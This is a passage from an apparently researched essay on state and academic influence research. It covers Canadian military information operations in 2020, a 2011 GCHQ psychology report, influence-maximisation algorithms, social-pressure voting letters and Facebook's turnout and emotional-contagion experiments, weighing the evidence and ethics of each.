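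In 2018 Jay Janzen, soon to be the senior military public affairs officer, proposed that the forces practise "ethical influence" on Canadians, as long as their messages were "truthful, transparent and helpful". Boudreau objects that someone has to decide who is being helped. He adds that NATO's official psychological operations are also supposed to be truthful and openly attributed, so Janzen's conditions would hardly distinguish ethical influence from psychological operations.

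The defence department's public affairs group then hired Emic Consulting, a firm led by a former SCL executive, to teach audience analysis and techniques for changing behaviour. The propaganda researcher Emma Briant revealed the contract in October 2020. She reported that it had cost more than a million Canadian dollars over two years and covered about 40 people, mostly public affairs officers, in six-week courses. The *Ottawa Citizen* journalist David Pugliese reported the same sum the next day. The department had about 310 military public affairs officers, including reservists, so at most about one in eight took the course.

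The tender also let the department keep using the method and course materials to build its own programme for "Joint Targeting, Information Operations and Strategic Communications". The contract therefore shows that Canadian staff had access to the method and that the department meant to use it, but not that they used it on anyone.

### The pandemic plan of 2020

On 8 April 2020 the Canadian Joint Operations Command, which runs the country's military operations at home and abroad, issued an information operations plan for the pandemic. The military was to help civilian authorities, for example in care homes. The plan also aimed to deter Canadians from civil disobedience and to reinforce their compliance with public health measures. Boudreau thinks it reads like a template from the war in Afghanistan. Under the plan, units were to carry out "village assessments", treat religious leaders as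 a key audience, and be ready to deploy loudspeakers on vehicles and portable radio stations. According to a later army review, using the radio stations in Canada would have been illegal because nobody had a licence for them.

The command had not sent the plan to its superiors for review. Vance ordered it withdrawn as soon as he heard of it, and Major-General Daniel Gosselin investigated how it came about. His December 2020 report records that the command's chief of staff had called the operation "a learning opportunity for all of us". The officer in charge of the section told Gosselin he had been excited to try the doctrine at home. Gosselin found that four unapproved concept papers had shaped how staff thought about information operations. He also blamed a mindset at every level of the command, including the top, according to WSWS (2021), a socialist news site that relayed the *Ottawa Citizen*'s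 account of the report.

In June 2021 the acting head of the forces and the department's top civil servant conceded that the whole strategic communications effort had been "incompatible" with government communications policy. They also said staff had mistaken unapproved papers for authoritative ones.

The public affairs group bought the training, but a different headquarters wrote the pandemic plan. No published document shows that graduates of the course worked on the plan, although headlines about SCL's heirs and about propaganda aimed at Canadians appeared in the same few months. If anything, the plan's contents suggest that graduates were not involved. Target audience analysis is supposed to begin with careful research on a particular population, and nobody who had done such research on Canadians would have started with village assessments. *Military leaders saw pandemic as unique opportunity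 to test propaganda techniques*, a press report on Gosselin's findings, likewise compares the plan's techniques to those used in Afghanistan.

The military did study Canadians during the pandemic, in a separate effort run by intelligence officers. *How Canadian military members violated intelligence-gathering rules during COVID-19* (Burke, 2026) describes an internal assessment that found three units had broken the rules between March and July 2020. One of them, the Precision Information Team, searched Twitter, Reddit and other sites to find out what people thought of the military's work. Its members had no background in intelligence, and they used their own computers at home because they had too few official laptops. They also followed the Black Lives Matter movement beyond what the mission required. Another unit wrote more than 50 reports, on subjects such as political debate about the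 pandemic.

This was at best Tier 3 work on Tatham's scale, and largely about attitudes. The assessment officially records improper monitoring, but it does not show that the monitoring helped anyone change Canadians' behaviour. In Ontario's care homes, the psychological operations staff also prepared ordinary posters, videos and other material in English, French and Mandarin about washing hands and wearing masks.

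Vance had verbally ordered the influence campaign to stop in April, but Burke reports that some activities continued for another six months, until Vance put the order in writing. CBC News reported in *Military reprimanded soldiers who raised concerns about monitoring Canadians online during COVID-19* (2026) that the military reprimanded soldiers who had raised concerns about the order to monitor Canadians.

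Questions about the monitoring continued after the pandemic. The Canadian Press' *Spy watchdog flags privacy risk from military's online intelligence activities* (2026) reports on a national watchdog's review of the military's online intelligence gathering from 2022 to 2025. The watchdog found that the military may lawfully collect public information from the internet, but did not consistently record which approved operation a search was for. The military had also failed to evaluate 15 companies that specialise in supplying information about individuals.

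### Evidence that the method worked

Tatham calls target audience analysis "tried, tested and proven". He says that SCL had spent over $40 million and 25 years developing it, that government scientific organisations had validated it, and that the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, had cited it as best practice. He does not name the scientific organisations or give any of their results, and the money and time SCL spent do not show that the method works.

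A fair test would be difficult but possible. An army could choose 40 similar districts, use the method in 20 chosen at random, run its usual campaigns in the rest, and count attacks in both groups. Neither Tatham nor Bell reports such a comparison, and a buyer in 2015 had to rely largely on the word of the people selling the method. Military customers may have kept results secret, good or bad, so the lack of published evidence does not prove that the method failed.

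Canada's experience was no more informative. Major Chris Wattie, who worked on information operations with the Canadian-led NATO force in Latvia in 2019 and 2020, wrote that measuring the operations' effects was "simply not a priority" for the staff. Only four of the nine military members of his group had any training in information activities. Another Canadian practitioner told Boudreau that his colleagues' greatest success was convincing their own leaders that they were having a serious impact.

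## The published psychology in a 2011 GCHQ report

On 10 March 2011 Mandeep Dhami, a psychologist at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), finished a 42-page report for the Joint Threat Research and Intelligence Group (JTRIG), GCHQ's unit for covert online operations. GCHQ got its psychology more directly than the soldiers who took courses in target audience analysis, who learned it second-hand from a contractor. Dhami names her sources, so anyone can now compare the published studies with what she told the agency about them. This makes her report the best-documented known case of such a transfer through open literature.

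JTRIG had about 120 staff. They worked against Iran's nuclear programme, the Taliban, online fraudsters and people who traded images of child abuse, and hoped to bring about regime change in Zimbabwe. Dhami interviewed 22 of them and seven colleagues from elsewhere in GCHQ, mostly for about an hour each, and reviewed the relevant research. The staff came from fields such as computing, chemistry, journalism and the police, and had mostly trained themselves on the job. They wanted help with persuasion, trust, believable false identities, and plausible excuses for never being able to meet or chat.

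The unit's staff had already done a good deal of influence work without psychologists. They told Dhami that they had posted persuasive videos, impersonated people in emails, circulated misleading material, and run false personas, including some that supported other false personas. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed the unit's existence in 2014. The Intercept published Dhami's report in June 2015.

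### Compliance and conformity

Most of the psychology in the report is textbook material. Dhami lists ways to get people to comply with a request, such as doing them a favour first, telling them others have already agreed, or starting with a small request. Psychologists had studied these techniques to explain why people buy, donate and volunteer. Robert Cialdini, whose textbook is on Dhami's reading list, also teaches readers how to resist them.

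Dhami's summaries are very short. In the "door-in-the-face" technique, someone makes a large request, expects a refusal, and then makes the smaller request they wanted all along. Her definition leaves out the refusal and the smaller request, so it would not help anyone who didn't already know the technique.

Dhami explains that people tend to conform to the views of groups they belong to, partly because they want to be right and partly because they want to be accepted. A minority can also win over a majority if its members are consistent, seem independent and resemble the majority in traits such as age. Researchers had studied this to understand how social norms form and how dissenters sometimes change them. The research would plausibly interest a unit that ran several personas at once, though she does not apply it to any particular operation.

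The report also includes Hovland's wartime research for the US Army, without naming him. Dhami advises planners to ask whether a message is one-sided or two-sided and how educated the recipient is, which are two of the factors Hovland's team examined in their 1945 radio trial. By 2011 these questions were so familiar from textbooks that she cited no experiment for them.

### Contact between groups

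The report advised a unit that described its own work with words like "discredit" and "disrupt", yet it includes research on reducing prejudice. In *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (2006), Pettigrew and Tropp combined 515 studies of 250,089 people in 38 countries to settle an old question about whether people become less prejudiced when they meet members of the group they are prejudiced against. The studies covered, for example, black and white neighbours in public housing, and attitudes to elderly or disabled people.

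The average correlation between contact and prejudice was about −0.21. Squaring that gives about 0.04, so contact accounts for roughly 4% of the variation in prejudice. Even this modest relationship might not be an effect of contact, since prejudiced people avoid the groups they dislike. Pettigrew and Tropp therefore separately examined studies in which people had no choice about the contact. The correlation was stronger in those studies (−0.28, against −0.22 where people chose freely), which is the opposite of what avoidance would produce. They also found no serious problem in most of their checks for unpublished studies with disappointing results, but after one correction the overall relationship was no longer statistically significant.

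The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1954 that contact reduces prejudice under four conditions: the groups have equal status in the situation, share goals, cooperate, and have the support of authorities or custom. Pettigrew and Tropp found that programmes designed to meet these conditions reduced prejudice more than other contact did (−0.29 against −0.20). But other contact usually reduced prejudice too, so they concluded that the conditions were "not essential".

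Dhami cites their review and then says that, "crucially", contact should be cooperative and on equal terms. This is closer to Allport's view than to theirs. She also gives the review's title as a test of "intergroup conflict theory".

She does not say how JTRIG might use the finding. *The contact hypothesis and the virtual revolution* points out that the review concentrated on people who met face to face, so any online use would have been a guess. A false persona adds another difficulty because the target never meets a real member of the other group.

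Even the civilian use of contact to reduce prejudice is now less certain than it seemed in 2006. *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp* found only 27 experiments that assigned contact at random and measured the results at least a day later. On average, contact reduced prejudice by a respectable 0.39 standard deviations, but the larger studies tended to find smaller effects. None of the 27 tested interracial contact among people over 25.

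### Leaders and friends online

Huffaker's study *Dimensions of Leadership and Social Influence in Online Communities* was closer to JTRIG's daily work. A companion article by Huffaker (2011) describes the study's 16 discussion groups, including ones for breast cancer patients, quilters, vegetarian cooks and people interested in gun rights. He hoped such research would help designers of online communities.

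He measured influence by counting the replies a person received, the length of the conversations they started, and how many of their words later writers repeated. If someone mentioned a brand of shoe and the people who replied named it too, that counted as influence. The leaders identified by these measures posted often, had large networks, and wrote assertively, emotionally and with a varied vocabulary. Dhami reported these findings in one sentence. The GCHQ linguists who wrote blogs under false names had told her they wanted to know how to attract an audience.

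However, none of Huffaker's measures shows that anybody changed their mind. A rude post about gun control might get fifty hostile replies, all containing the word "gun". He also observed the groups without intervening, so people may have posted more because others replied, and a newcomer who copied the leaders' style might have gained no influence. *Emergence of Online Community Leadership* (2015) still reported that much less was known about what makes leadership effective online than in ordinary organisations.

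The fourth borrowing came from *Groupthink and Peer Pressure*, a 2009 paper by Hui and Buchegger of Deutsche Telekom's laboratories in Berlin. They wanted to explain how people come to join groups on YouTube, Flickr and two other social networks. Using data on a million users, they estimated that friends had about 100 times more influence than the same number of strangers on whether someone joined.

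Dhami reports that friends are more powerful than strangers "in persuading a user to join". But the friends may not have persuaded anyone, since two friends who both like photography may join the same photography group without discussing it. An undercover officer also starts out as a stranger and has to befriend the user first. JTRIG's staff said they struggled to maintain more than two or three convincing personas at once and lacked photographs for them.

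### Dhami's doubts and recommendations

Dhami was more careful about the science than Tatham was about target audience analysis. She warned that most of the research had used narrow samples, such as white, middle-class, male American students, and might not apply to other people. This was a serious problem for a unit with targets in Iran, Pakistan and Zimbabwe. She also found little evidence that psychological profiling leads to accurate predictions, partly because people behave differently in different situations.

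JTRIG did little to routinely measure whether its operations worked. Staff suggested counting things such as views of a video or friends of a persona. Dhami noted that some of these were only indirect signs of success and that staff had thought little about how long any effect would last. She proposed checking whether targets had noticed, understood, accepted and remembered a message, and whether they had acted on it. That would be an improvement, but neither she nor the staff suggested a control group.

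She made seven recommendations:

1. JTRIG should train its staff in techniques of influence.
2. Dstl should test whether these techniques work in other cultures, and review research on influence online.
3. Dstl should find out whether staff could build psychological profiles from information on the internet.
4. Dstl should review what motivates people to commit particular crimes, and list ways to prevent crime online.
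5. JTRIG should assess the risks of its operations more fully.
6. JTRIG should draw up reliable measures of success.
7. JTRIG should write guidelines on good practice.

The third seems to conflict with her doubts about profiling, but Dstl might have shown, without finding out whether the profiles predicted anything, that staff could compile them.

The March 2011 report cannot show whether JTRIG followed this advice, because the operations that staff described had already taken place. Dhami says that some staff already used techniques such as imitation and returning favours, "and so these could be labelled as such". In those cases, she was giving staff a name for what they already did.

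There is better evidence that JTRIG had access to published psychology, though mostly to textbooks. Dhami's reading list has 18 items, and asterisks mark the eight that JTRIG had acquired. Six of those were textbooks or handbooks, and the other two were papers on offenders' decisions that Dhami had co-written. Pettigrew and Tropp's review, Huffaker's study, and Hui and Buchegger's paper appear only among the report's references. JTRIG's staff may have read only Dhami's brief summaries of them.

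### The dispute among psychologists

Later in summer 2015, The Intercept's *Psychologist’s Work for GCHQ Deception Unit Inflames Debate Among Peers* reported reactions from Dhami's fellow psychologists. Stephen Soldz, who had co-written two reports on health professionals' role in CIA torture, called her recommendations "deeply disturbing and grossly unethical". Bradley Olson, a former president of the peace psychology division of the American Psychological Association (APA), argued that psychologists violate their ethics if they knowingly use their expertise to guide deception, even if others make the deceptive statements.

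Peter Smith of the University of Sussex had co-written one of the textbooks that JTRIG acquired. He found Dhami's account of the psychology broadly accurate, but said that none of her sources advocated using it to deceive people. Dhami had also reviewed the ethics codes of British psychologists and criminologists, which call for things like informed consent. She concluded that parts of them would not apply to JTRIG and that it might need a "bespoke code". Smith disagreed, saying that JTRIG did not need different ethics from the rest of humanity.

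Dhami had a point about the codes. They were written for psychologists and criminologists, and most of JTRIG's staff were neither. People also can't give informed consent to a deception they don't know about. But Soldz and Olson could treat that lack of consent as a reason for psychologists to stay away.

Christian Crandall, a social psychologist at the University of Kansas, defended Dhami. He sat on the council of a society that had made her a fellow, and after what he called a "fairly quick look" he saw nothing for the society to investigate. He thought the report resembled what the US Army teaches its communication officers, and that it was a stretch to hold Dhami responsible if JTRIG behaved badly. Her lawyers said she had helped GCHQ understand psychology accurately and apply it responsibly, and that the law restricted what she could say in reply.

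She had already published a reply to Sara King's civilian guide to military influence, in the same month as the GCHQ report. She argued that armed forces would use psychology whatever psychologists did, so civilian psychologists should watch how the forces used it and try to prevent misuse. She also argued that staying out because the work involved deception might do more harm than good.

This is the strongest part of the defence, but it depends on the adviser restraining the client. Dhami recorded that some staff worried about the morality of so much deception. She recommended guidelines and advised JTRIG to define how much risk was acceptable. Yet she also suggested that better information on success might reduce "risk aversion" in the committees that approved operations, especially the "more ethically complex" ones, whereas someone who had come mainly to prevent misuse might have welcomed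 that caution.

The article appeared on the day the APA's council voted to bar psychologists from national security interrogations, which made a calm discussion harder. The vote followed the uproar over the association's role in the CIA's torture programme. The Intercept acknowledged that the two cases were very different and that nobody had accused Dhami of advising on torture.

### What withholding a paper would have changed

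Two other psychologists whose books JTRIG had acquired saw little to discuss. "Anyone can buy my book," Susan Fiske of Princeton told The Intercept. Joseph Forgas of the University of New South Wales said much the same, and added that democratic governments should supervise the use of such research.

The report would probably have been much the same without any single one of these works. If Cialdini had never written his textbook, Dhami could have found the same techniques in another one, and JTRIG was already using some of them. If Pettigrew and Tropp had not published their review, she could have cited Allport's 1954 book, and her advice might have been no different, since she gave Allport's conditions anyway. She used Hui and Buchegger's finding that people are more likely to follow friends than strangers into a group, which GCHQ could have worked out for itself. She left out the size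 of the difference, which was their least obvious result.

JTRIG is most likely to have learned something new from Huffaker's study, because few people would have had the patience to analyse so many messages. But Dhami's advice from it was roughly to post a lot, know many people and write with conviction. If Huffaker had not published, designers of patient support groups would have gone without a study made for people like them, and JTRIG would have lost very little.

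One objection to this reasoning is that every author can truthfully say their own paper made no difference, even if all the papers together made a large one. GCHQ might have been worse at its work without social psychology. But keeping the field from GCHQ would have required universities to stop teaching it to undergraduates, and no journal editor could bring that about by rejecting a paper.

JTRIG seems to have had a greater shortage of social scientists than of published research. The textbooks had been on sale for years, yet the GCHQ teams that helped to plan its operations told Dhami that they relied on common sense and cultural experience. Dhami, who was on secondment to GCHQ around the time she wrote the report, did the reading for them. She also suggested that JTRIG consider recruiting social scientists. A psychologist who objects to such work can therefore influence it more by declining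 a secondment than by withholding an article.

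## Experiments on voters and social networks, 2003 to 2016

The psychology that Dhami summarised for GCHQ came mostly from laboratories and textbooks. By 2011 other researchers were studying influence on a much larger scale, in mathematical models of whole social networks and in experiments on hundreds of thousands of voters. American political campaigns openly adopted one of their methods. Critics suspected that the US military was behind some of the other work, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

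### Choosing whom to tell first

A company giving away ten phones wants them to go to people whose friends will then buy one. The computer scientists Pedro Domingos and Matthew Richardson posed the general problem, now called *influence maximisation*, of which few people in a network a company should target to set off the largest chain of recommendations. *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2003) gave the first fast methods that provably come close to the best answer. The work was motivated by marketing, but the paper's examples of things that spread include "the rise of a political movement in an unstable society".

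One of their models is the *independent cascade*. It starts with a few chosen people, the seeds, who have adopted an idea. Each adopter gets one chance to win over each contact who has not adopted it, with a fixed probability of success for that pair. This continues through the new adopters until nobody new adopts. The influence of a set of seeds A, written σ(A), is the average number of adopters at the end. The task is to find the set of k seeds with the largest σ.

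Suppose a clinic can brief two of six people about a free flu jab. Ana has a 0.5 chance of persuading Ben. Ben has a 0.6 chance of persuading each of Cal and Dee. Eve has a 0.5 chance of persuading Fay. Nobody else influences anybody.

If the clinic briefs only Ana, she counts as one adopter and Ben adds 0.5 on average. Cal adopts only if Ana persuades Ben and Ben then persuades Cal, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Dee has the same probability of adopting, so σ({Ana}) = 1 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 2.1. Briefing only Ben gives a slightly higher total, σ({Ben}) = 1 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.2.

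The *greedy algorithm* picks the person with the highest score, then repeatedly picks the person who adds the most to the seeds already chosen.

| Person | Average adopters as the only seed | Average adopters added once Ben is a seed |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Ben | 2.2 | – |
| Cal | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Dee | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Eve | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Fay | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The algorithm picks Ben and then Eve, for an average of 3.7 adopters. If the clinic had picked the two highest scorers, Ben and Ana, it would have averaged just 3.2, because Ana can reach other people only through Ben.

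With six people, the clinic could have checked all 15 pairs. But there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten people out of a thousand, and nobody knows a method that finds the best set quickly in every large network. The greedy algorithm needs about 10,000 estimates of σ, and a computer makes each one by simulating the cascade many times. Kempe and colleagues proved that the algorithm always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible influence, minus a small allowance for error in the simulations. *Sketch-based Influence Maximization and Computation* (2014) gives the exact figure for s seeds as 1 − (1 − 1/s)^s, which is 75% for two seeds and falls towards 63% as s grows.

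The proof depends on diminishing returns. It treats the success or failure of each attempt at persuasion as decided at random in advance. A person then adopts the idea exactly when a chain of successful attempts leads to them from a seed. An extra seed can add only people whom the other seeds don't already reach, so it never adds more to a large set of seeds than to a smaller set within it. This is also true of the average over all the random outcomes. Mathematicians had already proved the 63% guarantee for any quantity that has diminishing returns and never falls as seeds are added.

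However, the guarantee applies only to the model. The algorithm requires a map of who influences whom and how strongly, which a foreign army will rarely have. In the model, a message also arrives intact or not at all, but the residents in Project Revere garbled a six-word slogan within three days. Kempe and colleagues found that their algorithm worked better than choosing the best-connected people, but they tested it by simulating cascades in networks of scientific co-authors.

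Health workers have since tried the idea with 713 homeless young people in Los Angeles, in a trial that Wilder and colleagues reported in 2021. An algorithm chose "peer leaders" to encourage their friends to protect themselves against HIV. Unprotected sex became less common where the algorithm chose the leaders, but choosing the most popular youths made no clear difference. The mathematics also has uses that involve no persuasion, such as deciding where to put contamination sensors in water pipes. In a longer version of their paper, Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2015) review work on rival messages that compete for the same people, and on limiting the spread of a harmful rumour or a "dangerous conviction", a term that a government might apply to terrorism or to its opposition.

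### The Michigan letters

One vote almost never decides an election, so political scientists have long wondered why so many people vote. Perhaps people worry about what others will think if they don't. Gerber, Green and Larimer (2008), in *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout*, tested this on 180,002 households before Michigan's primary election in August 2006. They randomly chose about 80,000 households, sent each of them one of four letters, and sent nothing to the rest. All four letters urged people to do their civic duty and vote.

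| Letter | What it added | Turnout | Difference from no letter (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.7% | – |
| Civic duty | Nothing | 31.5% | 1.8 |
| Researchers watching | Notice that researchers would check public records to see who voted | 32.2% | 2.5 |
| Household | Who in the household had voted in 2004, and a promise to send an updated chart | 34.5% | 4.8 |
| Neighbours | The same for the neighbours as well | 37.8% | 8.1 |

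Previous experiments had mostly found that a single piece of mail raised turnout by less than one percentage point. The letter about neighbours cost $1.93 for each extra vote, compared with roughly $20 for door-to-door canvassing and $35 or more for phone calls. This is unusually good evidence for a persuasion method, because the trial was large and randomized and measured turnout from official records instead of asking people whether they had voted.

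The setting was favourable, though, because only 17.7% of Michigan's registered voters took part in the primary, which left plenty of people for the letters to mobilise. The researchers had also excluded anyone who skipped the 2004 presidential election, many of whom had probably moved or died. According to J-PAL's *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout in the United States*, a summary by a research centre that promotes randomised trials, a later presidential contest overshadowed the effect. Many recipients of the letter about neighbours rang the number printed on it and demanded to be taken off the mailing list.

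Gerber and colleagues said they did not advocate shaming, but predicted that its low cost would make it "an inevitable development in political campaign craft". They had not invented the tactic. Italy used to post the names of non-voters outside town halls, and a political consultant had sent out the letters in two earlier, smaller trials. Campaigns could therefore have got the idea without the article, but they would have lacked a reliable estimate of how well it worked, which a consultant probably needs to sell it to a nervous candidate.

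### From Michigan to Iowa

The trade press passed the finding on to professionals. Campaigns & Elections' *I Know What You Did Last Election* reported the 8-point gain and the low cost. The same magazine's *Aggressive Use of Social Pressure?* later said that social pressure spread more widely after the Michigan study came out, and that "report cards" on people's voting became hugely popular, mainly among Democrats. In PoliticsNC's *It's a shame* (2016), a consultant recalled that he and his colleagues had spent years trying to scare people into voting, with limited success and no research on what worked.

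Most campaigns used a gentler version. In an experiment during Kentucky's 2007 election for governor, Christopher Mann found that mild wording worked almost as well as telling voters they were under surveillance. Hal Malchow, a Democratic consultant who had studied the tactic, had never seen a candidate send a letter listing someone's neighbours. He had seen a few organisations form to send such letters and then vanish after the election, so that nobody could work out who was responsible.

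In January 2016, just before the Iowa caucuses, the first contest for the Republican nomination, Ted Cruz's presidential campaign sent out a mailer in his name headed "VOTING VIOLATION" in red. A table gave the recipient and several named neighbours a percentage score and a letter grade for their voting. The campaign urged recipients to "CAUCUS ON MONDAY TO IMPROVE YOUR SCORE" and added that a follow-up notice might come after the caucuses.

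Paul Pate, the Republican who ran Iowa's elections, objected that there was no such thing as a violation for not voting. He told CNN (2016) and other outlets that his office never graded voters and did not keep records of who attended caucuses. Cruz said he would "apologize to no one" for using every tool to get people to vote. According to The Texas Tribune's *Cruz Draws Rebuke for Controversial Mailer in Iowa* (2016), the chair of his Iowa campaign, who had once held Pate's job, called the mailers a common practice.

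The scores also seem to have been wrong. Selby (2016), in *Did Ted Cruz gin up Iowa voter histories?*, interviewed David Peterson, a political scientist at Iowa State University who had received one of the mailers. It gave him a score of 55%, although he had voted in five of the six elections he counted. Peterson compared the scores of 20 recipients and neighbours with the state's voter file. Seventeen had a score of 55%, though according to the file one of them had never voted and another had voted 22 times. Only five of the 20 were registered Republicans. Jason Roe, a Republican consultant, doubted that the errors mattered, because anyone who recognised a neighbour's name would assume the campaign knew the rest.

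*In Iowa, Voting Science at Work* (Rogers and Acevedo, 2016) inferred from the mailer that Cruz had studied recent behavioural research. The campaign said only that it had copied a mailer the Iowa Republican Party sent in 2014. The table of neighbours and the hint of a follow-up closely resemble the Michigan letter, so the method probably came from that experiment, though Cruz's staff need not have read the study. Cruz's mailer applied similar pressure with inaccurate information, whereas the Michigan letters had shown real voting records.

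Cruz's win in Iowa and the record Republican turnout do not show that the mailer worked. The campaign announced no control group, and Selby could not find out how many people had received the mailer. It may also have annoyed some recipients into voting for somebody else.

### Facebook's turnout experiment

On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook ran a turnout experiment on nearly every US user over 18 who opened the site. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012), which reports the results, cites the Michigan trial among its evidence that social pressure gets people to vote. About 60 million users saw a reminder to vote, a button marked "I Voted", and pictures of up to six friends who had clicked it. Another 611,000 saw the reminder without the pictures, and 613,000 saw nothing. The researchers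 then matched 6.3 million users to public voting records.

The reminder with friends' faces raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.06 to 0.72. The reminder without faces had no measurable effect. Bond and colleagues estimated that the experiment added about 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 among the close friends of people who saw it. Most of the claimed effect therefore comes from the estimate for friends, which is less certain. Each close friend who saw the message seemed to raise a person's chance of voting by 0.22 percentage points, but chance alone could easily have produced an increase of up to 0.17 points.

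Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, reported a repeat of the experiment during the 2012 presidential election. The simple difference in turnout, 0.17 points, was too small to distinguish from chance. After adjusting for whether people had voted in 2010, the researchers estimated a difference of 0.24 points, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.44. They estimated 270,000 extra votes in total, two-thirds of them through friends.

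The Michigan letter about neighbours was about twenty times as effective per person as the 2010 Facebook message, but each letter cost 30 cents, while Facebook could reach the whole country almost for free. Facebook's reminder favoured no party, but a platform could quietly show such reminders only to one side's supporters. Epstein, Newland and colleagues (2026), in *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)*, tested reminders on a simulated Facebook and reported that they strengthened people's intentions to vote by more than 40% under certain conditions. The experiments that counted actual votes suggest a far smaller danger, though even a small effect could decide an election as close as that of 2000, when George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

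An army or a consultancy that read about the experiment could not have copied it, because it did not control Facebook's front page. It could have learned that friends matter more than slogans, but anyone who had canvassed would probably have known that already.

### The emotional contagion experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook ran an experiment on the News Feeds of 689,003 English-speaking users, which Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) described in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Facebook hid some posts with positive words from some users and some posts with negative words from others. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance, depending on the user, of being hidden on any one viewing. For control groups, Facebook hid a similar share of posts at random.

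When Facebook hid positive posts, the share of positive words in what people wrote fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When it hid negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06.

The paper concluded that people had caught their friends' emotions "without their awareness". But the experiment measured only the words people posted, which may not reflect how they felt. Someone whose friends are all complaining, for example, may hold back a cheerful post out of tact. The software also classed a post as positive if it contained a single positive word, so "not happy" could count. Even if the words did reflect feelings, a change of one word in a thousand would have been of little use to an operator who hoped to lower a population's morale.

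Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014) had reached a similar conclusion three months earlier, in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, without hiding any posts. Rain makes people's posts slightly gloomier, so the team checked whether rain in one city also affected the posts of friends in cities where it was dry. They estimated that each extra positive post led to about 1.75 more among the writer's friends. Kramer, the Facebook researcher, co-wrote both papers. The later one, in PNAS, added little to what was already known about emotional contagion.

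The dispute was mostly about consent, because nobody had asked the users or told them afterwards. According to the paper, they had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy when they signed up, but *Forbes* reported that Facebook added the word "research" to that policy four months after the experiment. Cornell University, where Guillory and Hancock worked, decided that its ethics rules did not apply because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. Yet the paper credits both with helping to design the experiment.

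In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014), Inder Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, stood by the decision to publish. He pointed out that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow federal rules on research with human subjects. But he was concerned that the company might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out.

In *Nature*, the bioethicist Michelle Meyer and colleagues replied to the critics that companies constantly test changes on their users, and that an outcry over a published test would lead them to stop publishing. That is a real risk, because the public would then know less about what platforms can do. But it is an argument against punishing publication, and Facebook could easily have told the users about the test afterwards.

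### The suspected military link

The suspicion that the Army was involved in the emotional contagion study began when Cornell said in a press release that the Army Research Office and the James S. McDonnell Foundation, a private charity, had partly funded it. After the outcry, Cornell corrected this and said that the study had received no external funding.

Critics also found that Hancock had received money from the Minerva Initiative, a Pentagon programme for university social science, for separate work on language in authoritarian regimes. The paper thanks Michael Macy, a Cornell sociologist with his own Minerva project, for his comments. These connections show that the researchers worked in circles where military funding was common, but not that the military paid for this experiment. Cornell had an obvious interest in making its correction, but the only direct evidence for Army funding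 was the sentence it withdrew, and the paper names no sponsor. For the 2010 turnout experiment, Bond and colleagues list only the McDonnell Foundation, the University of Notre Dame and the John Templeton Foundation as funders.

Campaigners openly acknowledged the Michigan study as the source of their report cards, whereas the Facebook experiments only resemble something an army might want to do. The military did openly sponsor other research on social networks.

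Robert Gates, then Secretary of Defense, set up Minerva in 2008 to pay for unclassified research relevant to national security. Macy's project, which the Air Force's research office managed, looked for the point at which a protest movement is large enough to keep growing by itself. *The Guardian* reported in June 2014 that its cases included the Egyptian revolution of 2011 and the Gezi Park protests in Turkey in 2013, and that the researchers would study Twitter posts to see who joined in and when. The work resembles Project Camelot, except that Minerva announced its grants. A government could use such work to anticipate a protest, but would not learn from the prediction how to persuade people to stay at home.

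In 2011 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative technology for the US military, announced Social Media in Strategic Communication, a programme of about $42 million. DARPA wanted tools to spot organised persuasion campaigns on social media, identify the people behind them, measure their effects and help send messages against them. The first three aims are defensive, but the fourth requires much the same skills as running a persuasion campaign.

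DARPA put a list of the resulting papers online. When *The Guardian* reviewed it in July 2014, shortly after the row over Facebook, it found studies of how Occupy activists used Twitter, how internet jokes spread, and why people follow or repost one another. In *Who Will Retweet This?* (2014), Lee and colleagues, some of them at IBM, built a system that predicted which strangers on Twitter would pass on a message if asked, and how soon. They tested it by asking real users to repost news on topics such as public safety and bird flu. This is the closest the published DARPA work comes to influence maximisation in practice. The system would work equally well for false rumours and flood warnings, but no public document shows that an American unit used it for either.

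The Navy's link to influence maximisation itself is looser. Tardos held a grant from the Office of Naval Research when she co-wrote the 2003 paper, and Kempe later won one of the office's awards for young researchers. The number of Tardos's grant suggests it dates from 1998, about three years before Domingos and Richardson posed the problem, so the Navy probably did not award it with propaganda in mind. The Navy has long funded many kinds of mathematics. The paper also acknowledges the National Science Foundation, the Packard Foundation and Intel.

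Some of DARPA's money helped people detect influence operations. In 2015 the agency had six teams compete to find automated accounts that were trying to sway a discussion of vaccines on Twitter. It also helped fund researchers at Indiana University who built a free public tool for judging whether an account was automated. Academics and journalists later used the tool to look for covert propaganda.

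## From public-policy nudges to military behavioural influence, 2008 to 2023

While Facebook experimented on its users, governments were trying out behavioural research on their own citizens, mostly in the open and for routine purposes such as collecting taxes. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein named this approach in their 2008 book *Nudge*. In 2023, researchers writing for the Dutch army defended military influence partly by arguing that people who are nudged can still choose for themselves.

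### How nudging entered government

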